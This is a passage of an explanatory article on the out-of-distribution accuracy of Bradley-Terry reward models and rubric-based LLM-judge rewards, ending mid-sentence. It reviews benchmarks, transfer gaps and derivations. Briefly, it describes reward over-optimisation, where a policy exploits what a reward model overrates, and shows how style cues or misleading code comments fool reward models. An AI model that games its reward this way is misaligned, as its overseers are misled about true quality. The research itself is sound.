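# Bradley-Terry reward models and rubric-based LLM-judge rewards outside their training distribution

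## What are the two kinds of reward, and what counts as out of distribution?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, then learns to follow instructions from worked examples. Most current systems are then trained with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. Some procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

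For some tasks, a short program can supply the reward by comparing the last line of a calculation with the known result or running code against its tests. *RubricHub* (2026), a paper on a dataset of grading criteria, points out that such training needs a clear ground truth. Much of what people ask for, such as a letter of condolence, advice about a lease or an explanation for a twelve-year-old, has none. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists partial credit, explanation quality, safety and pedagogy among the things that no external check can decide.

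The reward there also has to come from a model. Developers can train a Bradley-Terry reward model on many examples of one answer preferred to another. Or they can use a rubric-based reward, where they list what a good answer should contain and a language model grades answers against the list.

### Scores learned from pairs

A Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled as preferred (the chosen answer) and the other as rejected. The labeller is often not a person. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) assembled about 82,000 pairs from public sources, and an earlier reward model had labelled nearly three quarters of them.

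To turn pairs into scores, developers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. In the version given by the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each item has a hidden strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can take any value, turns this into

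P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

The reward model itself is an ordinary language model with one part exchanged. Normally the last layer converts the model's internal representation of a text into probabilities for the next word. A scalar head takes its place: a learned vector whose inner product with the representation of prompt and answer gives a single number, r, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write it. Training then minimises, on average over the pairs,

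loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1. The gap is +1, the predicted probability of the label is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's slope equals the probability that the model gives to the wrong order, so the misordered pair affects the weight update about 2.7 times as much as the correctly ordered one (0.73 against 0.27). A pair with a gap of +4 has a loss of 0.02 and barely affects the update.

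*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists the formula's assumptions about how annotators judge answers: every answer has one fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a normal one gives Thurstone's older model of choice. The preference data don't single out the logistic version, which is popular mostly because it is convenient and fits reasonably well.

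Sun and colleagues also contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. About 130 models met there in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is enough to estimate each model's strength directly. In reward modelling, the items compared are single answers, and each typically appears in only one comparison. N answers therefore yield N/2 comparisons, well short of the minimum, on the order of N log N, that direct estimation requires. Instead, the reward model has to predict an answer's score from its features, meaning the language model's representation of it, using a mapping from features to scores learned from the training pairs. This is interpolation when the answer resembles the training answers, but otherwise the score rests on a guess about how far the learned pattern extends.

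### Scores that come as a verdict

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It needs no preference pairs. A widely copied prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench instructs the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its judgment briefly, and then choose the better answer or declare a tie.

A generative reward model is an LLM judge trained on preference pairs. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) built several in *Generative Reward Models*. The simplest receives both answers and learns to put high probability on the token that names the preferred answer. Others write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

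A rubric-based reward scores an answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. The criteria are usually weighted and often specific to one prompt. An LLM judge checks the answer against each criterion, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts into a score. In *RubricArmor* (2026), the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets. A rubric made up only of yes/no questions is a checklist.

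Rubric-based rewards differ from Bradley-Terry reward models in at least five ways, any of which could account for a difference in results. The judge produces text rather than a number, may reason before giving a verdict, and uses written criteria. It is also frequently far larger than the reward model it is compared with, and usually has not been trained on the preference pairs in question. Reasoning, for example, can change accuracy substantially. Mahan and colleagues used one untrained 8-billion-parameter model to judge the same pairs in two ways, neither with a prompt-specific rubric. Its accuracy was 52%, barely above chance, when they read off its immediate choice, and 68% when they let it reason first and took the majority verdict over 32 samples.

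So a comparison has to make clear which difference it tests, and the better-designed ones do. Mahan and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry and generative models from the same base model on the same pairs, which holds size and data fixed and varies the form of the output. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) compares the same judge's verdicts with and without rubrics, so only the written criteria vary. *ActReview* (2026), on training models to write peer reviews, compares a case-specific rubric with both a judge that scores along a few general dimensions and a fixed rubric shared by all cases of a task. The comparison with the fixed rubric separates the benefit of having a rubric from the benefit of having one written for the specific case. Comparing a small Bradley-Terry model with a frontier model that uses a rubric can help someone choose between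 them, but it provides little evidence about rubrics.

The categories also overlap. The MT-Bench prompt already contains criteria, though generic ones. A generative reward model can also grade one answer at a time. Razin and colleagues describe a variant that asks the model whether the answer is good and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward. This gives a scalar score that comes from the model's token probabilities instead of a separate head.

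### Preference accuracy and the kinds of shift

The standard metric for all of these is preference accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half. Random guessing gives 50%. Preference accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, which is defensible for picking the best of several answers, since any rescaling that preserves the order picks the same one. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between scores, which preference accuracy ignores.

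Some benchmarks use a format other than pairs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives one correct answer and three wrong ones per prompt, so random guessing scores 25%. These scores can't be compared directly with accuracy on pairs. A reward model that had a 90% chance of beating each wrong answer, independently, would score 90% on pairs but would pick the correct answer out of four only 73% of the time.

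Accuracy is in-distribution when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, normally a held-out part of the same dataset. It is out-of-distribution when the test pairs come from a source that differs in prompts, answers or labelling. A few studies have changed only one of these at a time.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) creates a shift in prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles, with the same labellers for both. It creates a shift in answers by keeping the prompts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs on general instruction following, and generating new answers with newer models. GPT-4 labels the new answers using the original dataset's protocol.

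Answers can also change in wording alone. Razin and colleagues produced this token-level shift by paraphrasing or translating the UltraFeedback answers, which changes the words but leaves the meaning roughly intact. They contrast it with domain shift, a change of subject or task, which they tested by applying reward models trained on UltraFeedback to mathematics and code. A model can handle one kind of shift and fail at the other. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, translated the prompts, the answers or both, and in a second experiment inserted, deleted or replaced words at random at increasing rates. The second method lets researchers control the size of the shift, but LeVine and colleagues concede that past some point it is unclear whether the original label still holds. An answer scrambled badly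 enough is no longer better than its rival, so accuracy on such pairs becomes meaningless.

Labelling shift is a change in who labels the pairs or what standard they use. It differs in kind from the other shifts because making the model more robust would not remove the problem. If one group of annotators favours thoroughness and another favours brevity, a reward model that has learned the first group's preferences perfectly will score badly on the second group's pairs, because the two groups disagree.

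Most out-of-distribution tests train on one dataset and test on another, without separating the kinds of change between them. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They acknowledge that prompts, answer styles, annotation protocols and preference policies may all change together, so the experiments cannot attribute the drop in performance to any one of them. Such tests are a fair imitation of what happens when a developer uses an off-the-shelf reward model, but they are weak evidence about what causes the drop.

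Reinforcement learning also causes a distribution shift. The preference pairs contain answers that an earlier model or a person wrote (off-policy answers), but during training the reward model scores answers sampled from the policy itself (on-policy answers). As the policy's weights change, its answers drift away from those in the pairs. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises engineers to monitor this drift because the scores can become miscalibrated or easier to exploit. Unlike translation, which changes answers in a way unrelated to the reward, the optimiser moves them towards whatever scores highly, including whatever the reward model overrates. If this continues, it can lead to reward over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward a multiple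 β of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of its starting point. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting point.

### When is a benchmark unfamiliar?

Many published claims about unfamiliar data are based on *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the pairs come from the chat evaluations MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and others use adversarial examples from LLMBar, correct and buggy versions of code, or prompts that a model should or should not refuse.

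Whether this counts as out of distribution depends on the reward model. Mahan and colleagues trained one group of models only on UltraFeedback and another only on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic. RewardBench is out of distribution for both groups because its prompts, answers and method of choosing the winning answer differ from those in the training data. The size of the difference varies, because RewardBench's chat portion is closer to UltraFeedback and its reasoning portion is closer to UltraInteract.

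The case is much less clear for the public reward models at the top of the leaderboard, because their makers train on broad mixtures of whatever preference data is available. Liu and colleagues found that Preference 700K, a popular mixture, had long word-for-word matches with 800 RewardBench prompts, more than a quarter of the benchmark. Their own first dataset matched 673. The maintainers of RewardBench suspected that the overlap arose indirectly, because Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which had generated many of the training prompts, may have been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them.

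The overlap does not seem to have inflated the scores. After Liu and colleagues removed most of the matching pairs and retrained, overall accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger. They guess that the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflict with those RewardBench measures, which would make this a small case of labelling shift inside a supposedly contaminated dataset. But the team also compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, and choices made on that basis fit a model to the benchmark even if it is never trained on the prompts. When further filtering raised their scores to 96.8%, they wrote that they could not tell whether the gain came from overfitting or a better reward.

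Malik and colleagues built their successor benchmark largely to avoid this problem. They drew about 70% of its prompts from unreleased questions by real users and checked for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The drop can't all be attributed to unfamiliar prompts, because the newer test also has harder categories and the four-answer format, which by the arithmetic above can lower a good model's score by 17 points without any distribution shift.

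"Out of distribution" is defined relative to a set of training pairs, and an off-the-shelf LLM judge has none. Its pretraining text is vast and mostly undisclosed, and may well include the prompts of a public benchmark. So when a Bradley-Terry model trained on one named dataset is compared with a judge, a test set that is new to the model may already have been in the judge's pretraining text. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* uses Llama-3.1-405B, the model under suspicion in the RewardBench case, as one of its two judges, though on other benchmarks.

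## How much accuracy do Bradley-Terry models lose on unfamiliar data?

A Bradley-Terry reward model typically loses 5 to 10 percentage points of preference accuracy when it is tested on a different preference dataset. Some models lose nothing, while others fall far below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of this variation comes from how researchers calculate the loss.

Accuracy loss is usually reported as the raw drop, which is a model's accuracy on held-out familiar pairs minus its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs. The raw drop reflects both the shift and the difficulty of the new test set, which may have noisier labels or more closely matched answers. A fairer measure is the transfer gap, the difference in accuracy on the same unfamiliar pairs between the model and another one trained on data from the same source as those pairs.

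The raw drop in accuracy can differ a lot from the transfer gap. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.7% on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, 74.4% on votes from Chatbot Arena and 58.0% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human-labelled conversations. The raw drops are about 3 and 20 points. But the same base model trained on Arena votes scored only 74.1% on Arena, so the UltraFeedback model had no transfer gap there. The model trained on HH-RLHF scored 70.4% on that dataset, which leaves the UltraFeedback model with a gap of 12 points.

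### The first measurements

LeVine and colleagues took an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on English summaries, and tested it on pairs machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. Its accuracy in English was 72.3%. Translating only the prompts (the texts to be summarised) lowered this to 70.3%, translating only the answers to 65.7%, and translating both to 64.4%. Unfamiliar answers lowered accuracy about three times as much as unfamiliar prompts.

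They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A Bradley-Terry model's confidence in a pair is the probability it gives to the answer it scores higher. A well-calibrated model gets about 80% of pairs right when its confidence is 80%. The standard summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands, weighted by the number of pairs in each. The error was 14.5% in English. It rose to 20.0% with translated answers but fell to 10.8% with translated prompts.

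When LeVine and colleagues lightly scrambled the words in the answers at random, the model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original English. Mildly unfamiliar answers were therefore riskier, because the model's confidence did not reveal its errors. Translation had an effect similar to scrambling about 15% of the words. Completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the team expected, which suggests that the model scored answers largely without using the text they summarised. These results come from one small model on one task.

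The team also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using the quantity −ln(e^r₁ + e^r₂), which is high when both scores are low. Given one translated and one English pair, it gave the translated pair the higher value 77% of the time when both the prompt and answers were translated, and 63% of the time when only the prompt was. This is better than chance but too weak to detect unfamiliar pairs reliably. The quantity also depends on the absolute level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not fix, so it may not work for another model.

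*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* extended the test to nine Bradley-Terry models, made by training Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on each of three datasets. On five unfamiliar datasets, their raw accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points, with drops ranging from 3.4 to 14.2. The models trained on HH-RLHF had the smallest drops, partly because their accuracy was lower to begin with. They scored only 71% to 72% on held-out pairs from their own dataset, while one model trained on UltraFeedback scored 82.5% on its own.

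The paper mainly compared explicit Bradley-Terry reward models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A DPO policy still implies a reward, β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which measures how much more likely training has made answer y to prompt x. On familiar data the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate, with the Bradley-Terry model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data it was more accurate in over 90%, by about 3 points on average and 7 at most. It also remained more accurate when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the answers, to ones written by Llama 3 models.

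### Six datasets, trained on one and tested on the others

Le and colleagues ran the most systematic of these tests in 2026. They studied weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. For reference, they also trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, using 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, directly on the datasets' own labels, known as gold labels. The tables give these reference models' preference accuracy in per cent, Llama first and Qwen second, with the training data in the rows and the test data in the columns.

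| Trained on (helpfulness) | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

| Trained on (harmlessness) | Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
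| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

The transfer gaps can be read down each column. Le and colleagues put the average gap at 5.22 points over the 24 unfamiliar tests, but the gaps average 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

The gaps are largest, at 12 to 14 points, when a model is trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, or the reverse. The preferred answers in these two datasets also differ greatly in length, averaging 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Models trained on either of these human-labelled datasets show smaller gaps, of 2 to 6 points, on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. A change from human to AI labels therefore doesn't always cause a large loss of accuracy.

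Some of the gaps in the harmlessness table are negative. On PKU-SafeRLHF's own test pairs, models trained on RAIL beat models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF by 7 points, and models trained on Anthropic Harmless beat them by 3 to 5. A held-out split should favour the model trained on the same source, so the PKU-SafeRLHF training labels may be a noisy guide even to their own test set. Models trained on them also do badly on other test sets, with gaps of 8 to 10 points. The raw drop would be useless here, because the accuracy of Llama trained on Anthropic Harmless rises from 72.5% on familiar pairs to 92.6% on unfamiliar ones.

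The gaps for Llama and Qwen differ by at most 4 points on the same combination of training and test data, but they range from −7 to 14 points across combinations. At this model size, the choice of data affects the gap much more than the choice of base model does.

### Weak labels, anchoring and written principles

For the weak-to-strong students themselves, Le and colleagues report three metrics. Write A(S, T) for accuracy on dataset T after training on dataset S. Then:

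- raw gain = A_student(S, S) − A_teacher(S, S)
- out-of-distribution gain = A_student(S, T) − A_teacher(S, T)
- net transfer score = out-of-distribution gain − max(0, A_teacher(S, S) − A_student(S, S))

The third metric penalises a student that improves on unfamiliar data only by falling below its teacher on familiar data.

Their own method, representation anchoring, is based on the idea that training on a single dataset pulls a model's internal representations towards that dataset's peculiarities. During training, they keep a frozen copy of the original strong model. They add to the preference loss a small multiple of the mean squared distance between the frozen copy's last-layer representations of the answer and those of the model being trained. This lengthened training by about 14% in a representative run and adds no time when the reward model is in use.

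Anchoring was best or tied for best among four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons. When a Llama student was trained on UltraFeedback, anchoring raised its gain over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful from 0.6 points to 4.4. But a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 finished 2.6 points below its much smaller teacher on Anthropic Helpful even with anchoring, and changing the anchoring strength or layer did not fix this.

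On unfamiliar data, the anchored students scored on average 5.45 points below models trained on the target dataset's gold labels. Students trained on gold labels for their own source pairs still scored 5.22 points below those models, so weak labels account for only 0.23 points of the gap. Without anchoring, weak labels account for 1.15 points. Better labels on the same source pairs would therefore recover little of the loss.

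SEAM, one of the rival methods, is somewhat relevant to rubrics because its labels are based on written principles. The strong model writes rationales based on the principles, the weak model uses the rationales to choose a label, and the student trains on the resulting labels. With Llama models and HelpSteer3 as the source dataset, SEAM's student beat its teacher by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful and 6.25 on UltraFeedback, but fell 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3. The net transfer scores are therefore negative, at −5.7 for Anthropic Helpful and −9.4 for UltraFeedback.

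This result is weak evidence that written criteria improve accuracy on unfamiliar data and reduce it on familiar data. The 9.95 points are a gain over a 1-billion-parameter teacher. Against the 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels, SEAM's student was 1.9 points better on Anthropic Helpful and 3.4 points worse on UltraFeedback. HelpSteer3 was also a favourable case for SEAM, whose students beat their teachers in only 13 of all 24 unfamiliar tests. Their average shortfall against models trained on the target data was 8.05 points, the largest of the four methods. The student is also still a scalar reward model that is given no criteria when it scores an answer. The result suggests at most that labels based on general principles reflect less of one dataset's particular preferences.

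### The same content in other words

Switching datasets changes many things at once. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) instead altered RewardBench's own pairs in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. They tested seven leading scalar reward models and three generative ones. The table shows selected results for one of the scalar models, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward v0.2.

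| Change to the pair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| A random letter replaced in 30% of words | 91% | 85% |
| Paraphrase by another language model | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of wrong code | 93% | 22% |

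Paraphrasing lowered the tested models' accuracy by roughly 8 to 16 points. Some of this drop may come from errors the paraphraser introduced, since Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't risk such errors because it leaves the mathematics intact, so the 23-point fall shows how much of the original 95% accuracy depended on the formatting.

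The generative models also lost accuracy. The 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic fell from 92% to 82% under paraphrase and from 99% to 42% with the misleading code comments. The scalar model with the best original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind Skywork-Reward) separates the effect of style from that of correctness. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a flawed one, and rewrote each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark pairs every version of the correct answer with every version of the flawed one. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the flawed answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs.

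The top-ranked model, an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. It scored 28.4% on Hard pairs in mathematics, so in most of them it preferred the wrong solution because of how it was presented. Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 56.1% on Hard, so size alone does not remove the problem.

The result has held up in later work. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the public Skywork pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Over five runs, it averaged 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on pairs with matched styles, and 42.4% on Hard, where the style cue is reversed. As in the earlier result, accuracy was 28 points lower with the cue reversed than with matched styles. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the training pairs to counter the bias, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on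 Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy, leaving the overall score almost unchanged.

On RM-Bench, however, DPO did better. Liu and colleagues compared 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 models trained with each method on the same four datasets, and the DPO-implied rewards scored 2 to 5 points higher than the Bradley-Terry models. Bradley-Terry models may transfer better to other people's preferences without being better at spotting subtle errors when the style changes.

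### Differences between subjects

Accuracy also varies greatly by subject. Malik and colleagues tested the same early Skywork model on RewardBench 2, where it had to pick the right answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The model scored 96% on staying on topic, 93% on safety, 70% on factual accuracy, 63% on mathematics and 43% on precise instructions such as avoiding a particular letter. RewardBench 2 has no counterpart made of familiar data, so these scores show how accurate the model was but not how much accuracy it lost.

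More training data can raise these scores. A successor built on a Llama model of the same size scores 84.1% overall, compared with 73.1% for the original, and 66% on precise instructions. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers selected 26 million training pairs, about 300 times as many as the original had.

Whether a model is useful on a subject can also depend on its training data. On RewardBench's safety pairs, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 74% after training on HH-RLHF, 52% after UltraFeedback and 38% after Arena votes. These differences probably reflect a shift in labelling as much as a change of subject, because HH-RLHF includes comparisons made for harmlessness, whereas Arena visitors vote for whichever answer they prefer. Similar failures can occur in mathematics and code, as when one of Mahan and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models scored below chance on RewardBench's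 reasoning pairs.

Accuracy falls most when a feature that accompanied good answers in training accompanies bad ones in the test. Reversing the style cue lowers accuracy by 28 points, and a misleading comment in code can lower it by 70. Paraphrasing or changing the dataset usually lowers it by 5 to 15 points, and adding spaces around punctuation by 2 or fewer. The loss on unfamiliar prompts depends on how they differ from the training prompts. Translating prompts lowered accuracy by 2 points for the model that LeVine and colleagues tested, but Skywork-Reward v0.2 lost 25 points when Wu and colleagues encoded the prompt with a simple letter-shift cipher. Even for a single kind of shift, the average loss is a poor guide to the loss on a new dataset. In Le and colleagues' tests, moving between datasets with the same stated aim produced anything from a 7-point gain to a 14-point loss. Developers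 therefore have to label some pairs from a new source to measure the loss on it.

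## Why do Bradley-Terry models lose accuracy, and which remedies help?

A preference pair records which answer won but not why. If the winners in a dataset tend to be both more accurate and longer than the losers, a Bradley-Terry model can fit the labels by scoring accuracy, length or a mixture. Testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset can't show which of these the model has learned, because accuracy and length are correlated there too. The mixture depends on how training adjusts the scores.

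### The effect of one training step

Razin and colleagues worked out how a training step on one pair changes the score of an answer outside that pair. They assume that training adjusts only the scalar head, a vector u, and leaves the language model's representations fixed. An answer with representation h scores ⟨u, h⟩, so the loss on a pair is

−ln σ(⟨u, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩).

The gradient of this loss with respect to u is −g(h_chosen − h_rejected), where g = σ(r_rejected − r_chosen) is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves the head against the gradient, so u becomes u + ηg(h_chosen − h_rejected). The score of a new answer therefore changes by

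ηg⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩.

Training a Bradley-Terry model on a comparison raises its score for a new answer to the extent that the answer resembles the winner more than the loser, regardless of why the winner won. If an annotator chose an answer for its correct arithmetic, and only that answer had bullet points, the model also scores later answers with bullet points higher.

If the head starts at zero, the final score of a new answer is the sum of these changes over all training steps.

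The logistic curve affects the head's update only through g. Thurstone's normal curve would still move the head along h_chosen − h_rejected, but by a different amount. This suggests that changing only the loss formula will help little, and the evidence mostly supports that. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried adding a margin to the score gap and softening the labels, but neither change consistently improved accuracy on familiar or unfamiliar data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared public reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The models with modified losses all had lower average scores than the team's own earlier model, which used the standard loss, though the team does not extend this claim to other model families.

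### A toy case with two features

Suppose the representation has two features, substance and length. In every training pair, the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by 1 in substance and by 2 in length, so each training step adds a multiple of (1, 2) to the weights. If the weights start at zero, the weight on length is always twice the weight on substance.

At weights (0.6, 1.2), the score gap on a training pair is 0.6 × 1 + 1.2 × 2 = 3, and the model gives the correct order a probability of 0.95. If the better answer in a new pair has more substance but is shorter, a difference of (1, −1), the gap is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 and the probability of the correct order is 0.35. Further training makes this worse. Doubling the weights raises the probability to 0.998 on training pairs but lowers it to 0.23 on the new pair. A held-out test from the same source as the training data would show only the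 improvement.

RM-Bench's Hard pairs, in which the flawed answer has the more elaborate style, resemble the new pair. Models that score high on other pairs can fall below 50% accuracy on the Hard pairs for the same reason.

More pairs of the same kind would not help. Sun and colleagues prove that the error of a neural-network Bradley-Terry model shrinks to zero as the number of pairs grows, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the representation. But they average the error over pairs like those in training, so the proof does not cover other kinds of pairs. In the toy case, a million more pairs with a difference of (1, 2) would leave the weights on the same line.

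Pairs with a difference of (1, −1) do help. If some weights order every training pair correctly, long enough gradient descent turns the head towards the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1. With only the original pairs, that vector is (0.2, 0.4). With the new pairs added, the weights (w₁, w₂) must satisfy both w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The shortest solution is (1, 0), which gives length no weight.

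The toy model is slow to favor substance over length if counterexamples are rare. Suppose they make up a tenth of the training pairs. The first steps then follow the average difference, (1, 1.7), and the model at first ranks the counterexamples wrongly. As the gaps for the common pairs grow, their g shrinks and the counterexamples have more influence on the update. The weight on length levels off at about 1, while the weight on substance keeps growing and overtakes it. Developers usually stop after one or a few passes over the data, so a real reward model may keep some of the weight on length even when its training data contains counterexamples.

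### Paraphrases and new subjects

Real reward models have thousands of features, and training changes both their representations and their head. Razin and colleagues therefore trained all the parameters in their experiments. They compared ordinary Bradley-Terry models, which they call explicit reward models, with the implicit ones that DPO produces.

For implicit models, the change in a new answer's score also depends on the tokens in the answers. In the analysis, each similarity between representations has a coefficient that can be negative where the tokens differ, so raising the score of a chosen answer can lower the score of another answer with the same meaning. In a simplified setting with single-token answers, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model stays at exactly 50% accuracy on unseen tokens, while an explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that the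 maximum-margin direction ranks correctly.

They first tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement in one of four fixed wordings, and the rejected ones expressed disagreement. The explicit and implicit models, built on four small language models, all reached 100% accuracy on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

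The second test used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on UltraFeedback and another on RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. The table shows average preference accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar: held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift: paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
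| UltraFeedback | Domain shift: mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar: held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift: RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift: chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models trained on chat lost about 9 points when only the wording changed, so their representations of real answers encode some of the wording as well as the meaning. They lost 13 points when the subject changed. The models trained on mathematics fell from 97% to chance on new subjects. A direction that separates correct from incorrect derivations apparently does little to identify good chat answers. Their 98.8% on RewardBench mathematics may overstate how well they judge correctness, because the correct and incorrect solutions there always differ in format too.

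After training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points more accurate than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain why. The earlier finding that Bradley-Terry models transfer better than DPO therefore does not hold for every change of subject.

Implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them, so having to learn both does not explain their weakness. In a test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but never generated a valid route.

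Generative reward models that use the probability of the token "Yes" as the score behaved like the explicit models. Their score changes also depend mainly on similarity between representations, and they too reached 100% on the paraphrased agreements. Replacing the scalar head with a verdict token therefore does not change the basic mechanism.

### What reward models memorise

The derivation predicts that a reward model will pick up any feature that separates winners from losers, but it doesn't identify those features in real data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for them in two collections of human preferences. PRISM contains about 58,000 pairs from 1,396 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The other collection, an English-language part of the Community Alignment dataset, contains about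 137,000 pairs from 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers, all written by the same Llama model.

Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the probability that a reward model assigns to the correct order of each pair, both when the pair is in its training data and when it is not. The difference is the pair's counterfactual memorisation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 25 times on each dataset, leaving out a different selection of people each time, so that every pair was present in 20 runs and absent from 5. They then tried to predict these quantities from 84 features of each answer, such as length, politeness and compliance with the request, and from the datasets' information about the people and models involved.

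They found three patterns:

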